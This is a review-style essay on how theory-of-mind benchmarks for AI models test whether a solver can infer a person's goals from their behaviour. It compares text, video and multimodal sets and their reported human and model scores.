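The other remedy is to show more behaviour. Richardson and colleagues made animations in which a hungry bunny chooses among three fruits that have rolled away. One fruit is in view and the others may be behind a wall. If the bunny goes straight to the visible fruit, it is probably his favourite, though he may just be taking what is close. If he first looks behind the wall, sees the second fruit there and comes back for the visible one, he was probably hoping for the third, which is missing. Children were more likely to name the missing fruit as his favourite as they got older, while younger ones tended to name the fruit he ended up with.

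Emotional reactions are another source of evidence. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018), people could tell from someone's reactions what she had wanted. When she had watched an outcome without causing it, their accuracy in judging what she had believed depended on which reactions they saw.

### Five requirements for a goal question

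A question that tests goal inference has to meet five requirements. Each of the invented items below fails one of them.

1. The item leaves the goal unstated. "Lena has promised to bring her son a cupcake. She walks past a wine glass and opens the microwave. What is she trying to get?" The first sentence contains the answer, so this is a reading test. The question itself can also give the goal away, as in the Sally-Anne test.

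2. At least two goals are plausible beforehand. "Ravi goes into a storeroom that contains nothing but boxes of printer paper, and opens one. Is he trying to get paper or a salmon?" The salmon's prior is close to zero, so the solver can ignore what Ravi does.

3. The actions discriminate between those goals. "A closed microwave contains a cupcake and a salmon. Lena, who has seen neither, walks over to it. Which does she want?" The walk is equally likely for both, as in the first step of the worked example. Items also fail this check when the person has no real choice. Gelpí and colleagues point out that eating at the only restaurant in a small town reveals nothing about someone's tastes.

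4. The solver can recover what the person could see. "There is a wine glass in the kitchen. Lena crosses the room and opens the microwave, which has a cupcake inside. Does she want the glass or the cupcake?" If the glass is on the table, walking past it counts against it. If it is in a closed cabinet, she may be looking for a glass in the microwave. Its likelihood then rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the two options tie.

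5. Common sense alone doesn't pick the answer. "Omar comes home soaked from the rain. He walks past a book on the hall table and opens a cupboard with a towel inside. Does he want the towel or the book?" This item meets the other four requirements, but most people would say "towel" after the first sentence.

The fifth fault is that people or models can choose the right answer without seeing the actions, so the item doesn't show that they can infer a goal from behaviour. This is easy to miss because the actions do support the right answer, but deleting them and asking the question again will reveal it. One remedy is to pair the item with a second version, in which Omar walks past a towel in plain view and opens a cupboard with a book inside. A model that relies on what wet people usually want will get one of the two wrong.

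An item that meets all five can still have a badly worded question. If the question is what the student behind the building was trying to do, one person might answer "get Mexican food" and another "see which truck was there". Baker and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and noted that their model doesn't fully separate the two kinds of goal. MMToM-QA largely avoids it by asking which object the person "has been trying to get".

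## Checking whether a text benchmark tests goals

The five requirements matter only if a benchmark has goal questions, and Jin and colleagues argue that the commonly used text sets have none. Beside their comparison table, they write that such sets "do not evaluate goal inference". In their conclusion, they make the broader claim that existing text benchmarks had not evaluated how well models judge goals. A single text set with proper goal questions would refute the broader claim, but the narrower one could still be true if few people use that set.

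Their evidence is the table itself. They say little about why the gap exists, except that text sets adapt or extend the Sally-Anne test. Four reasons together would explain it:

1. The Sally-Anne test fixes the character's goal so that only her belief is unknown.
2. The makers of text benchmarks copied this design.
3. Prose tends to name purposes, as in "Sally looks for her marble", so a written story gives the goal away even if its author never meant it to.
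4. A written summary tends to leave out the route a person took and the objects they passed, which are the evidence for an unstated goal.

### Testing the reasons on actual items

The Sally-Anne test and MMToM-QA's belief questions fix the goal because a single action isn't enough to infer both a belief and a goal. This is a gap only when a benchmark has no questions that fix the belief and test the goal.

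Most text benchmarks leave out goals because their makers copied the design of psychological tests that also leave them out. The 2025 survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* lists more than ten recent benchmarks and traces most of them to established tests such as the Sally-Anne test and the Smarties task. In the Smarties task, a child finds pencils in a sweet tube and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The question is only about what the friend believes, so the friend doesn't need a goal.

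*CogToM* offers a finer check by comparing eleven earlier benchmarks on 36 abilities, eight of which come under desire or intention. It marks seven of the benchmarks as covering none of these eight: ToMi, FANToM, Hi-ToM, SimpleToM, OpenToM, MindGames (logic puzzles about who knows what) and EmoBench (a test of emotional reasoning). BigToM covers one, the influence of desires on actions, and its stories state what the character wants. EPITOME, an inventory of psychological tests, covers two. Only NegotiationToM, with six, and ToMBench, with all eight, cover most of the eight, and both date from 2024.

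A reader has to check a benchmark's questions as well as its stories to tell whether it tests goals. In OpenToM, the characters' personalities and intentions drive what they do, but the questions are about beliefs, emotions and access to information, not the intentions themselves.

Stories that state a character's goal are easy to find in *CoMMET*, where the stories come with pictures but mostly make sense without them. A boy called Leo tells his mother that he really wants the red race car, then shouts that he wants the blue robot instead. A different Leo collects rubber ducks and "wants the special duck wearing cool sunglasses". Marie tells her father which cookie she wants. Writers naturally say what characters want when they need readers to follow a story.

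Still, a writer doesn't have to do so. The text accompanying one MMToM-QA video describes Emily walking to the kitchen, opening the sixth cabinet, closing it and heading for the fourth, but doesn't state her purpose. It mentions a wine glass on a kitchen table, but only the video shows that her route took her past it. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in story-based benchmarks generally, which report high-level events, such as Sally entering the kitchen, but neglect spatial relations, motivation and the path a character takes.

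That omission is also avoidable, since "She walks past the wine glass without picking it up" takes only ten words. The last two reasons therefore describe writing habits and don't show that text can't test goals. The copied design is the main reason.

### Why another review found plenty of research on intentions

Ma and colleagues seem to contradict the claim that nobody tests goals, since they found that research concentrated on beliefs and intentions. In their table, ten benchmarks have a mark for the intentions behind actions, the same number as for first-order beliefs.

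Sorting the ten benchmarks by what the model receives resolves much of the conflict. Six involve cartoons, a grid or a simulated room. The other four, SocialIQa, COKE, ToM-in-AMC and G4C, use only text. COKE and G4C require the model to write text, and ToM-in-AMC is an inference task without the usual question-and-answer form. SocialIQa is therefore the only text-only question set of the kind Jin and colleagues were discussing, and they left it out of their table because it tests social intelligence in general. Of the text sets in both tables, only Triangle COPA is marked for intentions.

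The rest of the conflict comes from the word "intention", which in ATOMS means something a person has committed to doing. A question can be about an intention in this sense even if the intention is already stated in the story or anyone could guess it.

### Stated, guessable and inferred goals

Goal questions come in three kinds, which these invented items illustrate:

- Stated goal: "Hana loves window seats. The train has one window seat and one aisle seat left. Which will she choose?" The solver has to connect a want with an action, but the text gives the want.
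- Guessable motive: "Hana runs down the platform as the train doors start to close. Why is she running?" Nearly everyone in that situation wants to catch the train.
- Inferred goal: "Hana gets on a half-empty train. She walks past free seats in two carriages, looking up at every luggage rack, and goes on to the third. Is she looking for a seat or a suitcase?" Most passengers who have just boarded want a seat, so the solver has to let her behaviour overrule the usual guess.

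Two changes to an item are enough to classify most real questions. The first is to delete whatever the text says about what the person wants. If nobody can then answer, the question relied on a stated goal. If people still can, the second change is to alter the person's actions but keep the setting. If Hana waves at the guard instead of running, she still wants to catch the train, so readers could guess her motive from the setting. If she takes the first free seat on the half-empty train, the answer changes, so the original question did depend on what she did.

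Questions about hints are harder to classify. The introduction to *CogToM* gives the example of a comment on a room's temperature that is a veiled request to close a window. A different remark would suggest a different wish, so the question does test whether a model can infer what someone wants from evidence. But the speaker chose those words so that a listener would understand them, and the solver doesn't need to consider where the speaker has been or what they could see. A model could therefore do well on hints and still misread the woman who walks past the wine glass.

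Jin and colleagues count only inferred goals, while Ma and colleagues count all three kinds, so both can be right about the same set of benchmarks.

### SocialIQa and Triangle COPA

SocialIQa describes an everyday situation in a sentence or two and asks, among other things, why someone acted as they did. A typical item might read: "Dario brought a spare coat to the bonfire for his sister. Why did Dario do this?" The answer is that he wanted to keep her warm, and it would be the same if he had brought a blanket. Such questions are a useful test of whether a model knows what people usually want, but the motives are mostly easy to guess.

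Triangle COPA, the set about abstract shapes, is a stronger counterexample. A shape has no job or tastes, so a solver has less to guess its goal from. Suppose a small triangle is alone in a box with an open door. A large triangle approaches, and the small one crosses the box and shuts the door, presumably to keep the large one out. If it had instead gone out the door and moved away, the best answer would be that it was trying to escape. The goal depends on the movements, which a few sentences can describe. The set also covers emotions, so not every item is about goals.

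### ToMBench and CogToM

The text benchmarks that do cover desire and intention rely heavily on ATOMS. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 questions, of which 180 concern desires and 340 concern intentions, together 18% of the total, compared with 31% for beliefs. *CogToM* has 944 questions in its desire tasks and 903 in its intention tasks, together just over a fifth of its total.

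Both benchmarks divide these two categories into the same eight abilities. The last column below gives the kind of goal question each ability usually leads to, judging by its definition.

| Ability | What the solver has to do | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepant desires | Recognise that two people want different things | Stated |
| Multiple desires | Recognise that one person wants several things, together or in turn | Stated |
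| Influence of desires | Predict actions or feelings from what someone wants | Stated |
| Desire-action contradiction | Explain why someone acts against a stated desire | Guessable |
| Completion of failed actions | Say what someone was trying to do when an attempt failed | Inferred |
| Discrepant intentions | Recognise that the same act or result can come from different intentions | Varies |
| Prediction of actions | Predict what someone will do from what they intend | Stated |
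| Explanation of intentions | Give a plausible reason for something a person did or said | Guessable |

Persuasion stories clearly state the characters' goals. In ToMBench's simplified example, one person wants to go to the park with another, who doesn't want to go, and the question is how the first can persuade the second. The solver needs some social skill to pick a good argument, but the text already gives both people's wishes.

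Questions about failed actions come closest to what Jin and colleagues had in mind. They are based on a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, and then did what the adult had been attempting. In a text version, someone might push a key into a lock, fail to turn it, take it out and try the next key on the ring. The reader can infer that this person wants to open the door without being told. ToMBench has at least 20 questions for this ability. CogToM has 105, about 1% of the benchmark.

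A category average is therefore a poor measure of goal inference, and it can hide large differences even among simpler questions. In tests of 22 models, *CogToM* reports an average of about 95% on stories about multiple desires but only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, which tests whether a model recognises that another person's tastes may differ from its own or from most people's. Human annotators agreed on every answer in both tasks. Llama 2 7B, an early small model, scored below 20% on the yummy-yucky task. A model's average score on desire questions so depends a good deal on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

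### Wants that come out in a negotiation

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations between real people. Two participants play neighbours at a campsite and divide up packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, the model has to give each person's order of preference (the desire questions) and what each thinks the other's order is (the belief questions).

Each participant received a private order of preference before the negotiation began. The questions are about the order that the conversation has revealed so far, as human annotators judged it, not the private one. This is sensible, because a solver can't be expected to know about a preference that nobody has shown. It also means that the correct answer can change from round to round.

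Sometimes the participants state what they want. In one conversation, the second participant says in the third round that he really needs food and doesn't care much for water. The annotators rank food first, firewood second and water last. In the next round he offers to take three firewood, one food and one water, and they move firewood to the top. They inferred this new goal from what he was willing to give up, since he didn't state it, and all the evidence for it is in the text.

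The same conversation shows how easily such inferences can be disputed. In the fourth round, the first participant offers to give up two units of food in return for two of water and all the firewood. If the annotators had reasoned as they did about her neighbour, they would have ranked firewood higher for her too. They kept it last, where she had put it a round earlier when she said the forest was close enough. Perhaps they took her demand as a bargaining move. A model that gave more weight to her offer than to her earlier remark would be marked wrong, though its answer would be defensible.

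NegotiationToM's intention questions are less demanding. Chan and colleagues took labels for negotiating strategies from an existing dataset and converted them into nine intentions, such as building rapport, discovering the other side's preferences, appealing to fairness, describing a need or having no clear intention. For example, when a participant asks which item the other needs most, the right label is "discover preference". This tests whether a model can tell what purpose a remark serves in the conversation, but not whether it can work out what the speaker ultimately wants to get from the negotiation.

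### High desire scores and uneven intention scores in CoMMET

*CoMMET* reports separate scores for desire and intention, and the two are very different. It has 591 stories told over several turns, with questions along the way, and a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly. For 399 of the stories, the text alone is enough to answer the questions. The researchers ran these once with only the text and once with illustrations.

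| Percentage of stories correct | Desire, text alone | Desire, with images | Intention, text alone | Intention, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 67 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93 | 100 | 52 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 100 | 43 | 62 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 100 | 100 | 38 | 24 |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 98 | 93 | 33 | 48 |
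| Human volunteers | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |

The desire stories are easy because they state the desire. In one, the model is first asked whether it would prefer an apple or a chocolate bar. It is then told that Sam prefers the other snack and asked which one Sam will pick. Even the smallest model, with 11 billion parameters, rarely gets this wrong. A score of 100% shows that a model can apply a preference stated in the story.

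The intention scores vary much more, but they are based on very few stories. Every model's score is a multiple of 1/21, which implies that the category has 21 stories and that each is worth almost five points. Adding pictures raised four models' scores and lowered three models' scores by one to four stories each, which is too little to show whether pictures help with intentions. Claude Opus 4.7's lead over the smaller models is large enough to take seriously, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o differ by only two stories on text alone.

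The human figures are even weaker evidence. They come from eight unpaid volunteers, four who saw pictures with every story and four who saw them only where a story needed them. Some lost points for answers that were short rather than wrong. On one intention story, a volunteer explained a boy's action by saying that he wanted to show his drawing, but the full answer also had to mention that the drawing was in the yellow folder. The 67% therefore does not show that Claude Opus 4.7 understands intentions better than people do.

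That example also shows what the intention category contains. The volunteer knew from the story that the boy wanted to show his drawing, and the hard part was connecting that stated goal with the right object. Marie's cookie, in the same category, works similarly. She asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. The question is which cookie he will pack, and the answer is the medium one, because he thinks it is the biggest.

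Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the largest cookie. When told that the father had packed the medium one and asked why, they suggested that a big cookie might be too much for a snack. That motive is easy to guess, but the actual explanation depends on what the father could see. Readers need the picture to understand this story, and the best intention score on the 192 stories that need their pictures was 29%.

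Stories that combine desires with nested beliefs are harder than stories that test either alone. In the story about the race car and the robot, Leo's mother doesn't hear him change his mind. The shop has run out of race cars, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the toy he asked for was sold out. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. To explain his surprise, a solver has to see that Leo thinks she heard him, and so took her apology to be about the robot. On text alone, the best model got 57% of these stories right, although every model scored above 90% on desire stories and six of the seven above 70% on belief stories. The text states Leo's wish at every stage, so the difficulty comes from the beliefs.

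### Inferring a goal from a list of actions

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have a text-based task called goal recognition, in which the goal is never stated. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave it to four language models without any examples or training for the task.

A model receives a formal description of a small world, including the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. It also gets the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions, in order. It has to give each goal a probability and then name the most probable one, or all of them if there is a tie. The problems come from four worlds. In Blocks World the agent builds towers, in Driverlog it moves drivers, trucks and packages, and in Dock-Worker Robots it carries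 out long plans with many objects. Campus is much simpler, with only two candidate goals per problem. The average problem has about 14 candidates.

For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues ran an algorithm that counts landmarks. A landmark of a goal is an action that the agent must take at some point to reach it, whatever plan it follows. The algorithm finds the landmarks of every candidate goal in advance, usually by approximation, and then calculates what share of them it has seen:

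$$\text{score}(G, O) = \frac{\text{number of landmarks of } G \text{ among the observed actions } O}{\text{number of landmarks of } G}$$

Suppose four blocks, A, B, C and D, lie separately on a table, and the agent might be building any of three towers. For the tower with A on B and B on C, the landmarks are picking up B, putting it on C, picking up A and putting it on B. The other two towers also have four landmarks each.

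| Candidate tower, from the top | After the agent picks up B and puts it on C | After it also picks up D |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| D, B, C | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| A, D, C | 0/4 | 1/4 |

After two actions, the algorithm returns both towers that have B on C, and after the third it returns only the tower with D on top. The algorithm is much cruder than inverse planning, since it has no prior and doesn't estimate how likely an action was. It works because an agent pursuing a goal will sooner or later do everything that goal requires.

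An answer counts as correct if the true goal is among those named. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all four worlds, by how much of the agent's plan the model was given.

| Share of actions shown | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
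| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

The scoring rule is generous, because a model that named every candidate goal would always be right. This explains why GPT-5.4's score fell by ten points when it was given 30% of the actions instead of 10%, even though it had more evidence. It named 4.6 goals on average with 10% of the actions but only 2.0 with 30%, so it was less likely to include the true goal by luck. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead over the landmark algorithm has a similar cause, since it named 4.9 goals while the algorithm named 1.3.

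GPT-4o made some use of the extra actions, so Gusmão and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that it relied on general knowledge of these worlds and failed to use the additional evidence. It was right a steady 45% of the time while going from naming about four goals to naming about two. Random guesses of that size would have been right roughly 28% of the time at the start and 13% at the end. It still did far worse than the other OpenAI models, and in Dock-Worker Robots its score fell from 36% to 25% as it saw more of the plan.

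Two features of the set-up probably lowered the models' scores. The researchers removed actions at random, so a sequence might show a block being placed on another without showing anyone pick it up, and the prompt didn't explain that actions could be missing. Some models treated the sequence as impossible and gave up. The prompt also required the probabilities before any written explanation. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. It may have beaten the larger model simply because it reasoned at length before answering.

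Some errors were unrelated to goals. In one problem, GPT-5.4 was given every action but still gave the wrong final arrangement of ten blocks, which is a failure of state tracking.

These problems meet most of the requirements for a goal question. They never state the goal, and people don't usually prefer one tower of lettered blocks to another. The candidate goals also become easier to tell apart as the model sees more actions. But the agent knows everything about its world, as in the maze experiment with the aliens, so the model has no beliefs to infer and the agent has no closed cabinets to search. The results show that a written list of actions can test goal inference, but not how well a model would infer the goal of a person who is looking in the wrong place.

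### How far the claim holds

The narrower claim of Jin and colleagues is right for the text sets that appeared between 2018 and 2023. ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and the earlier set by Nematzadeh and colleagues ask where things are, who knows what, and what people believe. BigToM tells the reader what the character wants. SocialIQa asks about motives, but common sense is usually enough to answer. The wider claim, that no existing text benchmark had evaluated goals, was too strong, because Triangle COPA, a 2016 set that Jin and colleagues list in their own table, had evaluated them.

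Text benchmarks have covered desires and intentions since 2024, but most of the new questions state the goal or let the solver guess it. The exceptions are some preference questions in NegotiationToM, the questions about failed actions in ToMBench and CogToM, and the planning problems, which come from a different research tradition and don't involve people.

New benchmarks that test only beliefs also continue to appear. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adapts stories from BigToM and OpenToM into 2,415 items about whether a sight, sound, taste or other sensation should change a character's mind. For example, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. If the foam tastes of almonds, she has good reason to reconsider, but a carton of almond milk nearby isn't enough. The best model judged correctly in 86% of cases whether such a cue should change the belief, compared with 94% for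 three human evaluators. This is a harder and more interesting test of belief than asking where a character will look for a moved marble, but the answer doesn't depend on what Noor wants.

A model could get all 105 of CogToM's questions about failed actions wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of its overall score. Anyone who needs a text-based measure of goal inference therefore needs results for the particular question types that test it.

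## Choosing between text, video and both

Questions about what someone is trying to do are much easier to find in video benchmarks. Two of these, BIB and AGENT, adapt experiments on babies rather than the Sally-Anne test, and most of what babies seem to understand about other people is their goals. Both benchmarks appeared in 2021, as did PHASE, which was inspired by a 1944 film about moving triangles.

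### Endings that should surprise a model

In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, babies of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a toy bear on the right. The toys then switched places. The babies looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so they presumably expected the hand to reach for the ball wherever it was.

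*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test for AI systems. In one trial, the model watches eight short animations, seen from above, in which a simple shape crosses a grid to the same one of two objects each time. That object stays in roughly the same spot. Then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the shape takes a new route to its usual object. In the unexpected ending, it takes its usual route to the other object. The unexpected ending looks more like the eight earlier animations, so a model that has learned only where the shape tends to go will wrongly treat that ending as more likely.

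In the surprise-rating format, the model predicts what will happen next, either the next frame or the shape's next move, instead of answering a question. Its surprise score is the size of its prediction error. BIB uses the error at the worst-predicted step. The model gets a trial right if its score is higher for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would get 50% right.

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, use the same idea with a slightly more general formula:

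$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}(r_i^{+} > r_j^{-})$$

Here $N_+$ is the number of surprising endings to a trial, $N_-$ is the number of expected ones, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the model's surprise ratings for them. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the surprising ending has the higher rating and 0 otherwise. If a model rates two surprising endings 70 and 40 and the expected one 50, it orders one of the two pairs correctly and scores 50%. Only the order matters, so two models can have the same accuracy even if one barely distinguishes the endings.

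### What BIB and AGENT test

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) sums up BIB as five expectations about agents: they keep pursuing the same objects, have different favourites from one another, choose another object if their favourite is out of reach, take short routes, and take intermediate steps only when these help. In trials testing the last expectation, a shape fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object. Once the barrier is gone, the shape should go straight to the object without fetching the key.

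Gandhi and colleagues tested three small neural networks trained on thousands of practice scenes. On the preference trials, two of them scored about 48%, no better than guessing, and tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26% because it had learned which place the shape went to rather than which object, the mistake these trials are designed to detect.

Their scores on the key trials were higher, averaging 67% to 80%, but these averages are misleading. All three networks were right about 99% of the time when there was no barrier, but only 47% to 63% of the time when a barrier blocked the object and fetching the key made sense. They had apparently learned that shapes go straight to objects, which is the right answer in most of these trials.

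AGENT has three-dimensional scenes with ramps, gaps, doors and bridges. Its most interesting trials test whether a model can infer a preference from effort. For example, a cone might climb a medium-sized wall to reach one object but give up when the wall is high. To reach a second object, it climbs a low wall but gives up at a medium-sized one. These videos never show the cone choosing between the two objects. In the final video both objects are present, and the model should give a higher surprise rating if the cone goes to the second object than if it goes to the first.

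In another kind of trial, a character jumps while a screen hides part of its path. The screen then falls, and the model should rate the scene as surprising if there was no obstacle behind the screen. The remaining trials test whether the model also gives this rating when a character abandons its preferred object or takes an inefficient route.

Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate the endings from 0 to 100. A single person ordered the endings correctly 91% of the time, and the average of ten people's ratings was right for every pair. A neural network called ToMnet-G scored 90%, close to a single person's score, when it was trained on every type of trial, but only 65% on a type left out of its training. A model based on inverse planning, which compared the observed path with simulated ones, scored 96% and 94% on the same two tests.

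ToMnet-G's scores on individual trial types show how it reached 90%. It scored 100% on two types of preference trial, and 57% and 67% on the other two. In the two types where it scored 100%, the less preferred object was always behind the harder obstacle in the final video, so the network could predict the ending from the obstacle without remembering what the character liked.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model can understand a video. In the main experiments, both models received the exact positions and types of the objects, so neither had to find them in the picture. This matters when comparing a newer vision model's AGENT score with these figures.

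### PHASE and the 2026 retest

In the 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around, and viewers readily describe chases and escapes. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) contains 500 animations in this style, made with a physics simulator and each lasting 10 to 25 seconds. 100 of them are set aside for testing, which is why the comparison tables give two sizes.

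PHASE has the model watch two shapes and identify each one's goal instead of rating surprise. A goal might be moving an object to a particular corner or keeping the other shape away from something. The model also classifies the shapes' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. In one scene, a weak green shape struggles to move a pink object until a red shape comes to help. In another, the green shape is moving the object by itself when the red shape takes it away.

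*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the 100 test videos to test 200 people and several models. People identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025, did worse than people, and its judgements didn't match theirs well. The best model was again an inverse-planning system with a built-in physics simulator. Its accuracy on goals was statistically indistinguishable from people's in three of the four kinds of scene.

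In the fourth kind, competition over an object, it scored 59% and people scored 76%. A neural network trained on PHASE never recognised the adversarial relationship in these scenes. Two shapes pulling at the same object stay close and move together, as two friends carrying it would. To tell the two apart, a viewer has to notice that the movement is jerky and that neither shape makes progress.

People identify only 78% of the goals in PHASE, so a model that scores 80% is doing as well as they do. The same score on AGENT would be well below the average person's.

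None of the three sets has questions about beliefs. BIB's shapes can see the whole grid, so they can't be wrong about where anything is, and Gandhi and colleagues describe beliefs as a natural extension. Shu and colleagues left out false beliefs to test what children understand before they can pass a false-belief task. PHASE comes closest, since its shapes have a limited field of view and have to search for things. But in the simulator each shape already knows what the other wants, and the model being tested only has to name goals and relationships. A model could therefore score highly on these sets and still completely misunderstand the woman in the kitchen, whose behaviour makes sense only given what she has and hasn't seen.

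### What people lose without the video or the text

MMToM-QA uses both video and text. Its 134 simulated videos show someone looking for an object in a furnished apartment, with an average of 36 actions per video. The text describes the rooms, the person's actions and the contents of the containers, including closed cabinets. The benchmark has 600 two-option questions, with 100 for each of three belief types and 75 for each of four goal types.

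Jin and colleagues tested people with both video and text, with text alone and with video alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question type | The right inference | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | She is about to open the container that holds the object, so she thinks it is there | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.1 |
| False belief | She is about to open a container without the object, so she wrongly thinks it is there | 96.7 | 95.8 | 64.3 |
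| Long-term belief | She passed a container and hasn't gone back, so she thinks the object isn't there | 100 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Goal, true belief | She ignored one object and is heading for a container with the other, so she wants the other | 90.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 |
| Goal, false belief | She thinks one object isn't where she is heading, so she wants the other | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Goal, updated belief | She opened a container and took nothing, so she wants something that wasn't inside | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 |
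| Goal, future actions | She is moving towards a part of the room where the object is | 88.9 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| All beliefs | | 97.5 | 91.0 | 73.3 |
| All goals | | 88.5 | 74.0 | 64.6 |

Without the video, people score 14.5 points lower on goal questions and 6.5 points lower on belief questions, and the drop on beliefs comes entirely from the long-term questions. On the other two belief types, which are the closest to the questions in ToMi and similar benchmarks, people do just as well from the text alone. Text benchmarks have lost little by leaving out video because they mostly test these kinds of belief.

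Taking away the text lowers scores by about 24 points on both beliefs and goals. The camera can't show what is in a closed microwave, and it often misses part of the room. A viewer may see the woman walk up to the microwave without knowing there is a cupcake in it.

People did better with video alone than with text alone on two question types, long-term beliefs and goals after an updated belief. In both, the main clue is something the person in the scene didn't do, either check a container or take what she found. Perhaps this is easier to notice on screen than in a list of actions. The figures for single types are rough, however, because people answered only 120 of the 600 questions, about 15 to 20 per type, with five people answering each question in each condition.

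### GPT-4 and BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA in 2024

When MMToM-QA came out, the strongest general models did badly on it. The table compares them with BIP-ALM, an inverse-planning system, in the version that uses the small language model LLaMA 2.

| Percentage correct | Beliefs | Goals | Goals after an updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, video and text | 55.3 | 34.7 | 4.0 |
| BIP-ALM, video and text | 80.3 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
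| GPT-4, text only | 62.0 | 34.0 | 2.7 |
| BIP-ALM, text only | 82.3 | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4V, video only | 45.7 | 46.3 | 48.0 |

GPT-4 scored 2.7% on questions about goals after an updated belief, getting two right out of 75. Guessing would have gotten about 37 right, so the model was following a wrong rule. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed people want whatever is in the container they open, which would explain such a low score.

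The video-only result fits this explanation. Without the text, GPT-4V usually couldn't tell what object was in the container, so it couldn't pick that object, and its score rose from 4% to about chance. The mistake was also hard to correct. With two worked examples before each question, GPT-4's score on goals with a false belief rose from 42.7% to 100%, but its score on goals after an updated belief fell to zero.

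GPT-4's belief score obscures a similar pattern. Given only the text, it answered 97% of true-belief questions correctly but only 12% of false-belief questions, apparently because it based its answers on the object's actual location. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on GridToM.

The comparison between GPT-4V and BIP-ALM wasn't quite even. GPT-4V received eight frames from each clip, out of about 1,900 on average, so it may well have missed the moment when someone walked past a wine glass. BIP-ALM received exact object outlines and body positions from the simulator, and it had been trained on 1,000 other simulated videos. Some of its lead on the video conditions therefore came from better information. The text-only comparison is fairer, and BIP-ALM still led by about 25 points on goals.

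### Helping, hindering and guessing what someone else wants

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts two people in the same kind of simulated home. It has 225 interactions and 900 three-option questions, which are divided equally among beliefs, social goals and beliefs about the other person's goal. A social goal is whether one person wants to help, hinder or ignore another's plans.

In one example, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica sends him to a bedroom cabinet that doesn't contain one. She may be misleading him, or she may have made an honest mistake. The question removes the ambiguity by stating that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so she must be trying to hinder him. MMToM-QA removes ambiguity in the same way, but here there are three unknowns: what Jessica thinks is in the cabinet, what she thinks Kevin wants, and whether she wants to help or hinder him. Each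 question states or makes clear two of these and asks for the third.

Shi and colleagues also divided the evidence differently between video and text. They complain that in MMToM-QA both inputs cover the whole activity, so it is hard to tell which one a solver needed. In MuMA-ToM, the text may describe the first half of an event and the video may show the second, or the other way round. In other items, two people talk, and the solver has to connect what they said with what the video shows them doing afterwards. Humans answer nearly all the questions correctly.

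Splitting the evidence doesn't guarantee that a solver needs it. In another published example, the text describes David putting a book on a desk, and the video shows Sarah moving it to a coffee table. The three options are roughly these:

- Sarah thought the book was already where David wanted it, and moved it to help him.
- Sarah thought David wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to hinder him.
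- Sarah thought David wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to help him.

Only the last option makes sense, whatever happened in the apartment. To avoid ambiguity, Shi and colleagues paired each belief with a motive, but in this item the pairing also reveals the answer. A tester can check how often this happens by giving a model the questions and options without the scene.

### Why goals are the easy part of EgoToM

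*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses real recordings from cameras that people wore while cooking, sewing or working outdoors. Its 785 clips come from a large collection called Ego4D. The questions are about the wearer at a particular moment, with 351 on goals, 334 on beliefs and 354 on what the wearer will do next.

The results seem to contradict those from MMToM-QA, where both people and GPT-4 did better on beliefs than on goals. Here, people did better on goals, getting close to 90% right, compared with 70% for beliefs and 77% for next actions. Most models scored above 80% on goals when they had enough context, but at best a little over 50% on beliefs and actions.

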